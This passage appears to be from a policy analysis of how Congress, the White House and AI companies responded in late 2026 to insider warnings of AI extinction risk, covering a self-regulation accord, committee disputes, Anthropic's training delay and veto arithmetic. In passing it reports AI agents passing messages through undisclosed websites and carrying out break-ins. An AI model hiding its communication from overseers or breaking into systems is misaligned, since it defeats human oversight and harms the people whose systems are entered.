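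Trump presented the accord as an alternative to legislation. He told reporters that the companies agreed on "self-regulation" and that the Justice Department and the FBI already provided regulation "automatically". Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, had said beforehand that the meeting would be "an utter failure" without real guardrails. Johnson, who attended, had told Fox Business the day before, "We do not need a moratorium." Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes him as promising "steady hands" and no legislation. The accord may have made a law less likely in the short term by giving opponents of legislation an alternative to cite.

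### After the election

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, and their first argument about AI was over who would handle it. John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked both candidates for Senate leader to create a select committee. "There's a perception that we haven't done anything," he said. Cruz, who had agreed with much of the alarm in September, said that taking the subject away from existing committees "makes no sense", though he hoped the parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the new Congress. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* quotes both men.

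*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming House committee leaders also lobbied against a select committee, to protect their own powers. On 1 December, Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee of both chambers. Schumer had not said whether he supported one. By then, more than two dozen House members from both parties had formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group that plans to help write bills and quickly investigate AI malfunctions. Moran is one of its three chairs.

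On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision. In the same essay he wrote that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable", and he called for a law requiring "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or organisations they license. The law would also block companies from training or releasing models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

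Anthropic's CEO, whose staff had warned of extinction, proposed a rule that test results would trigger. The company's own delay in training is modest. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that pre-training would start in January at the earliest. The delay is also voluntary, so Anthropic can end it at any time.

Two days later Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" and a threat to "the very future existence of the human race". He also spoke about jobs, privacy, children, cyberattacks and recent disruptions to banking and air travel, and he argued that restaurants and toy makers face stricter safety rules than AI companies do. He answered the charge of alarmism by saying "Maybe my critics are right," but "I would rather be safe than sorry."

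In its report on the speech, Common Dreams (2026) wrote that Anthropic was "halting" development of its most advanced models. Amodei had announced a six-week delay, so an official who repeated that wording would greatly overstate the step.

### How much the extinction framing explains

The timing suggests that Coxon drew Congress's attention. OpenAI had admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack seven weeks before his post, but the many statements from Congress began in the days after the post. AI safety researchers had resigned over such worries before, apparently without the same response, so his resignation alone probably does not explain the attention either.

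In the same few days, however, six research groups reported that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten more undisclosed websites to pass messages to one another, and Anthropic published a detailed account of its own agents' break-ins. Members of Congress were also campaigning for re-election in a year when voters were angry about data centres. Coxon's warning might have received as little notice as most posts on X if he had published it in a month with no incidents, and he might still have made headlines if he had resigned over the break-ins without mentioning extinction. The case shows at most that an extinction warning from insiders can draw intense attention when officials already have evidence that something is wrong.

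There is little evidence about credibility, despite the many quotations, because nearly every official responded in line with an earlier position. Lieu had a bill, Cruz was negotiating one, the Pentagon was in a legal fight with Anthropic, and Trump opposed regulation. Their reactions show who was ready to believe the warning, but few officials visibly changed their minds about a speaker. The ranking member came closest, but was describing a general habit. It would be more informative to see whether committees ask Coxon or Hubinger to testify in 2027, and whether officials who called the warnings a hoax also disregard what Anthropic tells them about hacking.

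The record of *action* to early December is short. No federal law on catastrophic AI risk passed. California enacted a law setting rules for independent auditors of AI products within days of Coxon's post, but legislatures need much longer than that to pass a bill. The federal government made binding decisions about AI chips in November. The Commerce Department issued a rule on the 16th to stop Chinese developers renting restricted chips through data centres abroad, and a week later it placed export restrictions on seven Southeast Asian companies. In these cases officials had a named rival, specific companies and legal powers they could use at once, which people warning of extinction could not offer them.

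The alarm may even have hurt the Senate bill by encouraging some Democrats to ask for more and provoking Trump to attack the whole idea. The timing fits, since the talks went from near agreement to a standstill in under three weeks. But the headline on 11 September was that disagreements had "reemerged", so they predated the warnings, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) noted that Trump "remains" opposed to regulation. The election calendar would probably have stopped the bill anyway.

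Congress had little time to act in 2026, so its failure to do so does not count heavily against the warnings. It will have more time in 2027, but supporters of a law will need either the president's consent or enough votes to override a veto. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats. Ending debate on most Senate bills takes 60 votes, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which at full attendance means 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives. The data-centre bill advanced with 73 Senate votes, more than the 67 needed for an override at full attendance.
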